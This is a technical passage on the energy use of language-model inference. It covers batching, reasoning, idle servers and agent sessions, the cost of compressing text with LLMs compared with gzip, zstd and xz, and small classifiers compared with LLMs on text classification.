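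Oviedo and colleagues compared their preprint's estimate of 0.43 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B with a benchmark from the ML.ENERGY project at the University of Michigan, which gave about 0.55 Wh after an adjustment for number format. The agreement is somewhat weaker than it looks. The benchmark counts only GPU energy, so the preprint's estimate, which covers the whole data centre, should be higher than the benchmark, but it is lower. The preprint's conclusion that some well-known public figures are 4 to 20 times too high for a large service still seems sound, because those figures assumed little or no batching.

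### Joules per token on open models

Laboratory tests are less realistic than measurements of a commercial service, but other people can repeat them because researchers report the model, the chip and the load. Chung and colleagues, who run ML.ENERGY, made the largest set of such measurements, testing 46 models that produce text, images or video, in 1,858 configurations, on the H100 and its successor, the B200. For language models, they waited until the number of requests in progress had levelled off, then divided the energy the GPUs used by the number of tokens generated.

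Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TokenPowerBench*, measured the energy use of whole servers with H100s, using sensors for the GPUs, CPUs and memory. Solovyeva and Castor ran one programming task at a time on a smaller GPU, Nvidia's A10. The table compares some of the measured results, in joules per output token.

| Model and task | Hardware | Load | Boundary | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
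| Qwen 3 32B, chat | 1 B200 | Batch of 512 | GPU | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 32B, chat | 1 B200 | Batch of 128 | GPU | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning | 1 B200 | Batch of 128 | GPU | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3 235B A22B, reasoning | 4 B200s | Large batches | GPU | About 0.4 |
| Models of 3 to 4 billion weights, coding | 1 A10 | One request | GPU | 3.9 to 5.7 |
| Models of 6 to 7 billion weights, coding | 1 A10 | One request | GPU | 5.2 to 8.5 |
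| Llama 3.1 405B, several loads | 16 H100s | 48 to 63 tokens per second | Servers | About 40 to over 60 |

A 7B model that serves one request at a time uses over 30 times as much energy per token as a 32B model with a full batch. Most of the difference comes from the load, though the chips also differ. The load also affects the result for Llama 3.1 405B. Niu and colleagues' 16 GPUs produced at most 63 tokens per second in total, while eight GPUs produced thousands per second in the benchmarks behind Microsoft's estimate. Niu and colleagues' figure of 40 to 60 joules is accurate for a lightly loaded or poorly tuned system but would be wrong for a commercial chat service.

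Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Niu and colleagues found that increasing the batch size from 32 to 1,024 cut it by a factor of two to three, and most of that saving came before the batch size reached 256.

**Model size.** In Niu and colleagues' tests, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights used 7.3 times as much energy per token as one with 1 billion. Energy therefore grew much more slowly than the number of weights, although they describe it as growing faster. This is probably partly because a very small model leaves most of a large GPU idle. Mixture-of-experts models use less energy than their total size would suggest. In Chung and colleagues' tests, the dense Qwen 3 32B used 3.56 times as much energy per token as Qwen 3 30B A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token. The larger 235B A22B used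 more than the dense 32B because it needs several GPUs to hold all its weights.

**Precision.** Quantisation means storing a model's weights with fewer bits. For Llama 3.1 405B, Niu and colleagues found that going from 16 bits to 8 cut energy use by about 30 percent at every load they tried. Chung and colleagues found that the effect varied with batch size. At batches of 8 to 16, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, with a median increase of 30 percent, because the chip has to do extra work to convert between formats. At batches of 65 to 256, it used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons, with a median saving of 11 percent.

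At equal response times, the newer B200 chip used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons on language models, with a median saving of 35 percent. The B200's energy use ranged from 82 percent below the H100's to 53 percent above it. The H100 tended to use less energy when the response time was short and several H100s could divide the work.

Memory capacity can matter more than chip generation. A single H100 running GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had room for a batch of only 64. With two H100s, the batch could reach 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68 percent, even with both chips drawing power.

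Other parts of the server can also slow the GPU down. Chung and colleagues found that adding images to the input multiplied the energy per token by 1.1 to 5.2, and adding video multiplied it by 1.3 to 15. With an 8B model, the CPU couldn't prepare the images fast enough, so the GPU ran small batches and used power while it waited.

### Input tokens and output tokens

The energy an input token takes relative to an output token depends heavily on whether the machine serves one user or many. Solovyeva and Castor's figures imply that a 7B-class model handling one request at a time uses 0.03 to 0.04 joules per input token and 160 to 220 times as much per output token. Prefill, the stage that processes the input, used at most 3.4 percent of the energy when the models wrote short programs, but 65 to 84 percent when they read thousands of tokens of code and answered in ten.

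On a busy server, the gap in energy between input and output tokens narrows to less than a factor of two. Oviedo and colleagues list throughput figures for Llama 3.1 70B on eight H100s. With 128 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens per request, the server produces 17,464 output tokens per second, so each request takes up 117 milliseconds of server time. With the lengths reversed, it produces 1,840 per second, and each request takes up 70 milliseconds. If all input tokens take the same time, and all output tokens do too, these results imply about 0.031 milliseconds per input token and 0.055 per output token. At 7.9 kilowatts, that is an estimated 0.24 joules per input token and 0.44 per output token. These energy figures are rough because the benchmark recorded only speed, and the power is an assumption.

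Batching causes the change because it greatly reduces the energy per output token but has little effect on the energy per input token. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) describes the energy of prefill as negligible and finds that total energy rises linearly with the number of output tokens. That is a good approximation for short prompts, but it fails on a busy server when a request has thousands of input tokens and a brief answer.

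### The energy of long answers

Reasoning models use more energy mainly because they write more. Chung and colleagues compared ordinary conversation with graduate-level science questions, for which the models reasoned at length. The average answer grew about tenfold, from 717 tokens to 6,988, and its GPU energy grew about 25-fold, from 184 joules (0.05 Wh) to 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh).

Each token also took more energy with reasoning. Qwen 3 32B can run with reasoning on or off, so the two can be compared on the same model. One B200 could fit a batch of 512 in conversation but only 128 with reasoning, because long reasoning answers need much larger KV caches. Energy per token at the largest possible batch rose from 0.151 to 0.312 joules. Even at the same batch size of 128, reasoning took 1.5 times as much energy per token, because the chip had more cache to read. The energy for a whole answer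 rose from 95 to 2,192 joules.

This casts some doubt on Microsoft's figure for long queries. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that long answers have 17 times as many tokens as ordinary ones but use only 13 times the energy, so energy per token falls by about a quarter. They had no benchmark data beyond 4,000 output tokens and assumed that throughput stays level from there, which they acknowledge probably makes the estimate too low. If energy per token rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1, as it did for Qwen 3 32B, a 5,000-token answer would take about 8 to 11 Wh instead of 3.9. One model on a newer chip isn't enough to establish the correct figure, but Microsoft's estimate does seem too low.

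Solovyeva and Castor found that three of the ten models they tested kept writing after they had finished the program, adding blank space and other unneeded text until they reached the length limit. When asked for step-by-step reasoning, CodeLlama-7B averaged 1,765 tokens and 10,069 joules per task and solved 26 percent of the tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 74 percent, with an average of 107 tokens and 576 joules per task. Stopping the three wordy models once they had a working program saved 44 to 89 percent of the energy. *Babbling Suppression* (2026) later tested the same idea on ten models and found savings of up to 65 percent for Python programs and 62 percent for Java. Checking whether a program works also takes energy, and the method gave a net saving in 73 percent of cases.

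### Idle machines

Most benchmarks keep the machine busy from start to finish. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, says this makes published figures too low for many real installations. In *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026), it argues that businesses running their own models may have uneven demand and long idle periods, so the same hardware can produce very different results. In *The problem with energy per token* (2026), it adds that a cluster's output also depends on how its owner configures it.

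Idle time matters because a server draws a lot of power while it does nothing. Oviedo and colleagues put their eight-H100 server at 2.7 kilowatts when idle and 11.3 at its peak. Suppose it runs at full output for a share u of the time and is idle for the rest. Its energy per token is then

(2.7 + 8.6 × u) / (u × T)

where 8.6 is the difference between peak and idle power, and T is the full output in thousands of tokens per second. The table applies this to Llama 3.1 405B at 3,662 tokens per second. It uses peak power for a full load, so the first figure is higher than the 2.2 joules above.

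| Average output | How the work arrives | Average power | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Full batches all the time | 11.3 kW | 3.1 |
| 20% | Full batches a fifth of the time | 4.4 kW | 6.0 |
| 20% | Small batches all the time | 7.9 kW | 10.8 |
| 5% | Full batches a twentieth of the time | 3.1 kW | 17.1 |

At 20 percent use, the energy per token roughly doubles if the work arrives in bursts. It rises about 3.5-fold if requests are spread through the day, because the server reads the weights all day for small batches. (The 7.9 kilowatts in that row is an assumption, set at 70 percent of peak.) A business with a few dozen users is probably closer to the second pattern. Even an idle server uses 65 kilowatt-hours a day.

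Large services can avoid much of this by pooling demand from many users. Idle machines account for 10 percent of Google's figure. Oviedo and colleagues assume that demand on a large service varies between 50 and 100 percent of capacity over a day, which adds 8 percent. Good data on use are hard to find for smaller installations. Smolaks (2025) reports in *GPU power management is a work in progress* that GPU servers have the low use and high idle power familiar from older business computing, but the report's opening gives no figure for inference.

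One way to deal with the problem is to publish two numbers. Boettiger, who tracks the footprint of models hosted in Berkeley, California, calculates an "all-in" figure for all the energy a model uses while it is loaded, and a "working" figure for only the minutes when it produces more than five tokens per second. The first is the right one for an electricity bill, and the second is closer to the energy used by one more request on a busy machine.

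Estimates can also be too high. A common method is to multiply the number of GPUs by their maximum power, which gives only the highest possible energy use (University of Michigan, 2026). Mosharaf Chowdhury, one of the researchers behind ML.ENERGY, blames the confusion on a lack of publicly available direct measurements.

### Agent sessions

An agent is a system in which a model works through a task in many steps, for example by searching files, running programs and reading the results. Each step usually requires another call to the model, and the input includes the earlier text. Boettiger points out that a single visible response can involve tens of thousands of input tokens across hidden calls, so counting only the output would miss much of the energy.

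Few whole sessions have been measured, and most available figures are estimates. The throughput data in Oviedo and colleagues' paper give a rough scale. For Llama 3.1 70B on eight busy H100s, a request with 500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens works out at about 0.30 Wh for the server. With 20,000 input tokens and the same output, the figure is 2.8 Wh, about nine times as much. An agent that made ten of these longer requests would use 28 Wh, excluding cooling, which is more than 100 median Gemini prompts use.

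That assumes the server processes the whole input again on every call. It can instead keep the KV cache between calls and process only the new text, which Oviedo and colleagues expect to reduce energy use significantly. The saving depends on how often the cache is still in memory when the next call arrives. They also warn that agents vary widely, and that running tools or several model calls in parallel may use more energy than any single long answer.

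*What's Your AI Footprint?*, from We Eat Robots, reports that one heavy user logged an average of 12.7 million tokens a day in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and equates this to about 15 percent of a typical US household's energy consumption. If that refers to electricity, of which a household uses around 29 kilowatt-hours a day, the estimate comes to 4.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or 1.2 joules per token. The token count comes from a log, but the energy per token is an assumption about models whose size and hardware Anthropic hasn't disclosed. The energy figure could easily be several times too high or too low, especially if many of the tokens came from a cache.

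Mytton argues that energy per query is becoming a weak measure for this kind of work, and proposes measuring energy per completed task instead. An operator would then have to follow a task through every model and machine involved, and decide how much of each machine's idle time to count toward it.

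## How does a language model compare with gzip, zstd and xz per byte of text?

A language model can compress English text to less than half the size that common compression programs achieve, but it uses thousands to millions of times as much energy. Lossless compression preserves every byte of the original file, so the methods can be compared by compressed size, time and energy, without judging the quality of the result.

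Gzip, zstd and xz are the usual conventional compression programs. Zstd is built for speed, while xz is slower and makes smaller files. All three replace repeated strings of characters with short references to an earlier copy in the file. They have no general knowledge of English, so they save little on a phrase the first time it appears.

### Turning predictions into a smaller file

Researchers compressed text with neural networks as early as the 1990s. Much of the current work on large models builds on Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, who showed that any program that predicts text well can also compress it well. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A method from the 1970s called arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to store the token that actually comes next. A token with probability p takes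 up

−log₂ p bits

so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10.

*Waiting to Decompress*, which Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues presented at a database conference in January 2026, illustrates this with the phrase "the quick brown fox". Its example model gives "fox" a probability of 0.7 after the first three words. The other probabilities in this table are invented.

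| Word | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1/16 | 4 |
| quick | 1/512 | 9 |
| brown | 1/2 | 1 |
| fox | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Whole phrase | 0.00004 | 14.5 |

The phrase is 19 bytes long, or 152 bits. To compress it, the program divides the line from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible first word, and makes each slice as wide as the word's probability. It keeps the slice for "the", divides that slice among the possible second words, and so on. After four words it has a slice about 0.00004 wide, and any number inside that slice identifies the whole phrase. The program can pick one with at most 16 binary digits, so 19 bytes become two. If the last word had been "cat", with a probability of 0.05, it would have taken 4.3 bits instead of 0.5. A poor prediction makes the file longer but doesn't introduce an error.

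To decompress the file, the program runs the same model and checks which slice contains the stored number. That slice gives the first word, "the", which the program feeds back to the model to get the slices for the second word. It can't work out the slices for "fox" until it has recovered "brown", so decompression needs one model call per token, in order, as decode does. The compressor already has the whole text and can process many tokens per call, as in prefill. To make better use of the GPU, programs cut a file into a few hundred pieces and recover the next token of every piece in each call.

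Compression and decompression have to produce exactly the same probabilities, and GPUs don't guarantee this. In 16-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 2,048 and then subtracting 2,048 gives 0, because the format can't represent 2,049. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and a tiny difference in one probability can garble everything after it. In *Investigating the Fundamental Limit*, Armstrong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compressed a book on one model of Nvidia GPU, but decompressing it on another failed at the twelfth token. It worked once they rounded the language model's scores to three decimal places, which made the file only slightly larger. Rounding makes mismatches less likely but can't rule them out, since a score close to a rounding boundary can still round differently on two machines. *Meet LLMc* (2025), from the University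 of Washington's SyFI Lab, describes an open-source compressor that instead uses special GPU routines whose results don't depend on the batch.

### What the model already knows

Delétang and colleagues compared a language model with conventional compressors on a gigabyte of Wikipedia. Gzip reduced the text to 32.3 percent of its original size, and LZMA2, the method used in xz, reduced it to 23.0 percent. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, reduced it to 8.3 percent. But decompressing Chinchilla's file requires the model, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes. When the weights are counted as part of the compressed file, Chinchilla's result rises to 14,008 percent of the original size.

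Whether to count a model's weights as part of the compressed size depends on how much text the model will compress. Chinchilla saves 14.7 percentage points compared with LZMA2, so it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of text before the space saved matched the size of its weights. A model with half a billion weights takes up about 1 gigabyte and would reach that point after roughly 5 gigabytes of text. The weights add little to the total for a large archive, and Kipf and colleagues leave them out on the grounds that the same model can serve any dataset. For a single file, counting them determines which compressor does best. With weights counted, the best system in the Chinchilla comparison was a network with 3.2 million weights, trained on the first tenth of the same text, which compressed the text to 17.7 percent of its original size.

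Another way to avoid storing a model is to train it on the file during compression and repeat the training during decompression, as the program NNCP does. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) reports that one of the top two entries in the Large Text Compression Benchmark, a public ranking, uses NNCP. The other is a variant of CMIX, which combines the predictions of many smaller models.

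Language models also compress text better when it was in their training data. Armstrong and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to compress *Alice in Wonderland* by a factor of 20.5, but news articles written after the model's training by a factor of only 10.7. Zstd compressed the articles by a factor of 3.1, so the model clearly does more than recall memorised text. However, the news sample was only 14.5 kilobytes, which gave zstd very little earlier text to refer back to. Most of the other tests use Wikipedia, which was very probably in the models' training data, so their results may be somewhat better than an owner of private documents would get.

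A language model can compress data that isn't prose less than zstd does. Armstrong and colleagues' system first tries zstd on each block and calls the language model only if zstd shrinks the block by a factor between 1.05 and 3. The lower limit excludes data that looks random, such as encrypted files, and the upper limit excludes very repetitive data. Zstd compressed one of their test files, a spreadsheet of about a megabyte, by a factor of 15.9 in under half a second, while an earlier LLM compressor had taken 36 hours to reach 12.4.

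### What it costs to compress a terabyte

Kipf and colleagues asked how long a file would have to be stored before the savings on storage covered the cost of compressing it with a language model. They rented an Nvidia L40S GPU from Amazon at $0.804 an hour for the language models, and a single core of an ordinary server processor at $0.019 an hour for the conventional programs. They tested on 100 megabytes each of Wikipedia text and Python code. Their fastest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, compressed the Wikipedia text by a factor of 7.77 at 57.5 kibibytes (59 kilobytes) per second. Giving the model eight times as much earlier text raised the factor only to 8.01 and cut the speed by more than half. In the slides for their talk, they put the cost of compressing with a language model at more than 400 times that of the conventional programs.

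They calculated that the language model would pay off after 10 years compared with storing the text uncompressed, and after 120 years compared with conventional compression. The 10-year figure doesn't follow from their inputs. At 57.5 kibibytes per second, compressing one tebibyte (1.1 terabytes) takes 5,185 hours and costs $4,170. Uncompressed storage costs $240 a year, and shrinking the data by a factor of 7.77 saves $209 of that. Breaking even would therefore take 4,170 / 209, or about 20 years.

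To get 10 years, the GPU would have to run twice as fast or cost half as much, and Kipf and colleagues state no assumption that would explain the difference. The 120 years is consistent with the $4,170. On the same Wikipedia text, *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) reports a compression factor of 3.06 for zstd and 4.30 for the strongest conventional program tested. The language model would then save an extra $48 a year compared with zstd, breaking even after 88 years, or $25 a year compared with the strongest program, breaking even after 167. Comparing it with conventional programs is also more useful, since hardly anyone who cares about storage costs would leave text uncompressed.

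Both break-even times hold only if nobody ever reads the data. If reading is as slow as writing, restoring the tebibyte once costs another $4,170 and doubles the wait. Restoring it with zstd costs a few cents at most.

### Where the time goes

Two further studies, both from autumn 2026, tried to make LLM compression faster. Adams and colleagues used the same half-billion-weight Qwen model on an A100 GPU. In their starting version, the arithmetic coder, which ran on an ordinary processor, took 97 percent of the time because it received and processed a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each step. The coder needs only the slice of the probability range that belongs to the actual next token. Compression became 19 times as fast when the GPU sent only that slice.

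Adams and colleagues' optimised version compressed the Wikipedia text by a factor of about 7.1 at 0.035 megabytes per second. Zstd ran at 587 megabytes per second, almost 17,000 times as fast. The language model's top speed is uncertain because the abstract gives 0.181 megabytes per second, a test of different coding software gives 0.49, and a comparison of datasets gives 0.005. The 0.035 figure seems the most reliable because the paper reports nearly the same speed in four experiments, each with its compression factor, and other groups have measured similar speeds. Adams and colleagues also compare a factor of 11.2 on program code with 3.06 for zstd, but the zstd figure is for Wikipedia text, and code is easier for zstd to compress too.

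*The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this by comparing all the programs on the same files. The tests used an H100 and another version of the half-billion-weight model. The table gives the results for Wikipedia text. Uncompressed text has 8 bits per byte, and the number after each conventional program's name is its effort setting.

| Program | Bits per byte | Compression, MB per second | Decompression, MB per second |
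|---|---|---|---|
| gzip 9 | 2.98 | 14.1 | 199 |
| zstd 3 | 2.90 | 207 | 1,185 |
| zstd 19 | 2.46 | 4.5 | 1,246 |
| xz 9 | 2.41 | 3.2 | 107 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.88 | 0.081 | 0.043 |

The language model's output is 2.7 times smaller than xz's. For code it is 2.4 times smaller, with the language model using 0.58 bits per byte and xz using 1.38. Zstd at its highest setting uses 1.40. But decompressing a 1-gigabyte text file would take the language model over six hours, compared with about nine seconds for xz and less than one second for zstd.

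Yan and colleagues identify which parts of the decompression work software can eliminate, including copying about 151,000 probabilities per token from the GPU to the CPU. In the version they started from, this copying and the arithmetic coding took 68 percent of the decompression time. Moving most of the work onto the GPU made decompression three times as fast and compression nearly six times as fast, with practically no change in file size. Arithmetic coding now takes less than 3 percent of decompression time, so a faster coder would save little time.

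The rest is mostly model calls, one for each token in a piece of the file. Yan and colleagues tried to reduce their number by having the model predict several tokens at once. With six tokens per call, the speed roughly doubled, but so did the size of the compressed text, to 1.78 bits per byte. The model has to predict the sixth token without the five before it as input, and its top prediction is right only 10 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the next token. For code, even four tokens per call made the files larger than those from xz. Yan and colleagues also tried using a small model for the easy tokens and a 7-billion-weight model for the rest. This saved little time, partly because a call to the small model isn't much faster when the GPU handles only one piece of text.

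The number of calls in a row may be unavoidable, but each call could probably be much faster. In the tests above, a call takes 23 milliseconds and recovers one token for each of 256 pieces, or about a kilobyte of text. Memory bandwidth isn't yet the limit for such a small model. An H100 at full speed could read the model's weights in 0.3 milliseconds, do the arithmetic in about the same time, and read the KV cache in at most another millisecond. Yan and colleagues' figures imply that a call takes around 15 milliseconds even for a single piece, so most of the time seems to be fixed overhead from starting many small GPU operations.

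In *Diffuse to Compress*, Nardone and Ferragina (2026) try to avoid processing tokens one at a time. They use a diffusion language model, which starts with every token hidden and can fill in several positions per step, in any order. The compressor can therefore vary how many tokens it handles per call. With an 8-billion-weight model, their fastest setting reduced text to 24.6 percent of its original size, with compression and decompression both running at about 21 kilobytes per second. They call this up to four orders of magnitude faster than earlier LLM compressors, but those were very slow. Yan and colleagues' ordinary model decompresses twice as fast and makes files less than half as large, though it has one-sixteenth as many weights and was tested on different text.

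The papers' comparisons with earlier software are generally hard to trust. Kipf and colleagues measured their own program at 59 kilobytes per second. Yan and colleagues got 14 kilobytes per second from its public version on a faster GPU, and Adams and colleagues got 1.8 from what they describe as the earlier implementation. Differences in settings explain some of this gap, since Yan and colleagues let the model see more of the earlier text. Still, the reported 6-fold and 19-fold speedups can't simply be applied to Kipf and colleagues' costs. The three groups' optimised programs compress at 35 to 81 kilobytes per second when they use arithmetic coding and predict one token per call. A simpler coding method raised Yan and colleagues' speed to 101 kilobytes per second but made the compressed text about 50% larger. At $2 an hour for an H100, compressing a tebibyte at 81 kilobytes per second would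 cost about $7,500, more than on the cheaper GPU that Kipf and colleagues rented.

### Joules per megabyte

None of these groups measured energy, but their speeds allow an estimate. Dividing a chip's rated power in watts by its speed in megabytes per second gives joules per megabyte. The A100 is rated at 400 watts and runs the language model at 0.035 megabytes per second, so it uses about 11,000 joules per megabyte. If a processor core draws about 10 watts, zstd at 587 megabytes per second uses 0.017 joules per megabyte. By this estimate, the language model uses roughly 670,000 times as much energy per byte.

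The next table applies the same method to Yan and colleagues' speeds, with 700 watts for the H100. All the figures are estimates.

| Program | Compression, joules per MB | Decompression, joules per MB |
|---|---|---|
| gzip 9 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| zstd 3 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| zstd 19 | 2.2 | 0.008 |
| xz 9 | 3.1 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8,600 | 16,200 |

Compressing with the language model takes about 180,000 times as much energy as with zstd at its fast setting, but only about 2,800 times as much as with xz, which searches thoroughly for repeated strings. Decompression takes little energy with all the conventional programs because they only have to copy strings from locations given in the file. To decompress, the language model uses 170,000 times as much energy as xz and nearly 2 million times as much as zstd.

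A direct measurement supports the estimates for conventional compressors. *GIC-DLC* (Aczel, Jenny and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy a processor uses to save and open PNG images, a format that uses the same compression method as gzip. It multiplied the rise in the processor's power above idle by the time per pixel. With one byte per pixel, saving took 0.32 joules per megabyte and opening took 0.04. The estimates for gzip are 0.7 for compression and 0.05 for decompression, but they include idle power. Images aren't text, so the agreement shows only that 10 watts per core gives figures of the right size.

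The GPU estimate is less certain. A chip that spends most of its time waiting draws less than its rated power, so the true figure for the GPU could be half or a third of the estimate. The estimate also leaves out the rest of the server, which makes it too low. Neither error is large enough to account for a several-hundred-thousand-fold difference.

Better software could narrow the gap. At 11,000 joules per megabyte, the half-billion-weight model uses about 0.05 joules per token. Chung and colleagues measured 0.15 joules per token, only three times as much, for Qwen 3 32B on a busy B200, a newer chip, and that model has 64 times as many weights. Karfakis and colleagues' energy figures for arithmetic and memory reads on an A100 suggest a lower limit for the small model of about 0.001 joules per token, or roughly 250 joules per megabyte, if 256 pieces of text share each reading of the weights.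 This estimate leaves out the KV cache and the chip's idle power. It is still about 15,000 times what zstd uses, because the model performs about a billion operations for every four or five bytes of text.

### Archives that nobody reads

LLM compression makes the most sense for data that someone has to keep but will probably never open, such as old logs or records kept for legal reasons. The owner pays for compression once and saves on storage every year, and a petabyte in ordinary cloud storage costs more than $200,000 a year. There is plenty of such data. Kipf and colleagues' slides cite a forecast by the market research firm IDC that classifies 60 percent of business data as rarely used from the moment it's created. Adams and colleagues cite a study of Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse service, in which 86.6 percent of tables had no rows added or deleted during the study period.

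But owners of rarely used data can move it to cheaper storage. Kipf and colleagues calculate their break-even times at $20 per tebibyte per month, while Armstrong and colleagues use $0.0036 per gigabyte per month for Amazon's archive service, or about $4 per tebibyte. At that price, compression saves only a fifth as much each year. With Kipf and colleagues' speed and GPU price, the language model would take about 100 years to pay for itself compared with storing the data uncompressed, and more than 400 years compared with using zstd.

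Armstrong and colleagues' measurements don't support their claim that, over the decades an archive lasts, savings on storage make up for the energy used in compression. Their system took about 22 minutes to compress a 150-kilobyte book on a single RTX 3090, a consumer GPU rated at 350 watts. At that rate, a gigabyte would take nearly 2,500 hours and 875 kilowatt-hours, or about $87 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Storing the gigabyte uncompressed for ten years costs 43 cents. Processing many blocks together on each GPU would greatly reduce the electricity cost, but that cost would have to fall 200-fold just to equal the full cost of storage.

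The archive argument is even weaker in terms of energy, because storing a byte uses very little. Compressing a terabyte of text at 11,000 joules per megabyte takes about 3,100 kilowatt-hours. If a 20-terabyte hard disk draws 7 watts all year, the smaller file saves about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of disk energy a year compared with zstd, so recovering the energy used for compression would take more than 5,000 years. With three copies of everything, it would take somewhat under 2,000 years. This estimate leaves out the energy used for cooling and for making the disks, which would have to be enormous to change the result.

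An archive must also remain readable for decades. To read one compressed with a language model, its owner must keep the exact weights and the software that splits text into tokens, and must reproduce the same arithmetic. Yan and colleagues guarantee exact recovery only when both runs use the same GPU design and the same routines, and few data centres will still have H100s in 2050. A conventional format like gzip has a short published specification that a programmer could implement on any computer.

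Kipf and colleagues expect LLM compression to become economically viable within the next decade, because the price of GPU computing has been falling much faster than the price of archive storage. They don't say whether they are comparing it with uncompressed storage or with conventional programs. To bring the 120 years down to 10, computing would have to become 12 times cheaper while storage prices stayed the same. That is a fall of about 22 percent a year for ten years, which is plausible, especially if software improves too. At the archive service's price, computing would have to become 60 times cheaper, a fall of about 34 percent a year. Nardone and Ferragina consider ordinary language models too slow to be practical even for archives, which is why they turned to diffusion models.

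## How do the costs compare on tasks that either kind of software can do?

A small classifier can sort text into categories with a tiny fraction of the energy a language model uses, and on some tasks it is at least as accurate. Unlike lossless compressors, classifiers make mistakes, so their energy figures mean little without their error rates.

### Sorting comments about nuclear waste

The most detailed energy measurements come from Germany's environment agency. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) used 378 public comments about where Germany should store its high-level radioactive waste. The models sorted the comments into 14 categories, which would help officials forward each one to the right department. For each of ten random splits, the researchers trained classical models on half the comments and tested all the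 models on the other half.

The comparison included two classical methods, logistic regression and XGBoost. Logistic regression, a linear model, gives each feature of a text a weight for each category and picks the category with the highest weighted total. XGBoost combines many small decision trees. Both used features that were either counts of words, counts of two- and three-letter sequences, or a sentence embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of the text. The embedding comes from a neural network with 278 million weights, so a linear model that uses it isn't purely conventional software.

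Eleven language models, the largest with 72 billion weights, received each comment and a list of category names but no labelled examples, a set-up called zero-shot. The table gives some of the results on H100s, with energy per comment calculated from the totals.

| Model | Accuracy | Wh for 189 comments | Joules per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, letter sequences | 41% | About 0.0001 | 0.002 |
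| XGBoost, letter sequences | 47% | About 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| Linear, sentence embeddings | 57% | 0.12 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45% | 5.6 | 106 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 5.9 | 112 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 48.6 | 926 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51% | 48.7 | 927 |
| DeepSeek Llama 70B (reasoning) | 46% | 702 | 13,400 |

The linear model with sentence embeddings was the most accurate, and it used about one four-hundredth of the energy of the best language model. Only two of the eleven language models beat XGBoost with letter sequences. The reasoning version of Llama 70B used 14 times as much energy as the ordinary version and gave slightly worse answers. The highest energy use was nearly six million times the lowest, though the smallest figures are very rough because those runs lasted about a hundredth of a second.

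None of the models could safely do this job alone, since even the best put 43 percent of the comments in the wrong category.

Energy use also depended on the chip. Qwen 2.5 7B used 5.6 Wh on an H100 but only 2.9 Wh on an A30 and 2.6 Wh on a V100. Both are less powerful chips, yet the model finished sooner on them. The H100 was more efficient for reasoning models, which generate enough text to make use of its speed. Splitting Llama 70B between two machines nearly doubled its energy use.

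### Four more datasets

Zschache and Hartwig repeated the experiment on four public English datasets, with 200 texts for training and 200 for testing. On each dataset, at least one language model beat the classical models.

| Task | Linear model with embeddings | Best language model | Its accuracy | Its energy, Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 4 topics | 83% | Llama 3.1 70B | 88% | 34 |
| Yelp reviews, 1 to 5 stars | 43% | Qwen 2.5 72B | 68% | 38 |
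| Film reviews, positive or negative | 79% | Jamba Mini 1.5 (tied with two others) | 91% | 8 |
| Emotions, 6 kinds | 59% | DeepSeek Llama 70B | 61% | 670 |

The linear model used at most 0.04 Wh on each task. For news, it used 0.0021 Wh, while Llama was five percentage points more accurate but used about 16,000 times as much energy. For emotions, the best language model was two points more accurate than the linear model. For star ratings, the gap was 25 points. The linear model got most ratings wrong, so it is a poor substitute for a language model that got two thirds right.

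Some of the low scores probably reflect the test set-up. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 1 percent on news, where random guessing would give about 25 percent. It most likely gave its answers in a form the test software didn't accept.

### Is the comparison fair?

The classical models learned from 189 labelled comments, while the language models were given only the category names. Two of the names were "geoWK", an abbreviation for a set of geological criteria, and "Anwendung geoWK", the application of those criteria. A reader who knew only the names would struggle to tell which comments officials had put in each category. Zschache and Hartwig say they would add background about the categories in real use.

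The energy figures have errors in both directions. The researchers had no access to the CPUs' power sensors, so their software estimated CPU energy from the chips' maximum rated power, which makes the classical models look less efficient than they are. But the language models seem to have run with little batching, which raises their energy use. Two H100s took 164 seconds to process 189 comments with Qwen 2.5 72B. Throughput figures from Oviedo and colleagues for a similar model suggest the same job would take about 8 seconds at full load, assuming 300 input tokens and 20 output tokens per comment. Energy would then fall from 927 joules per comment to about 80, still 35 times what the linear model with embeddings used.

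In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) used newer language models and many more labels. They trained a version of naive Bayes on 10,000 to 11,000 labelled texts per task. This decades-old method compares how often words and pairs of words appear in each category. They also tried few-shot prompting, which puts some labelled examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on the task. The last column of the table gives the time to classify one news story on its own.

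| Model | Product reviews, positive or negative | News, 4 topics | Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 88.2% | 89.1% | 71.2% | 0.03 |
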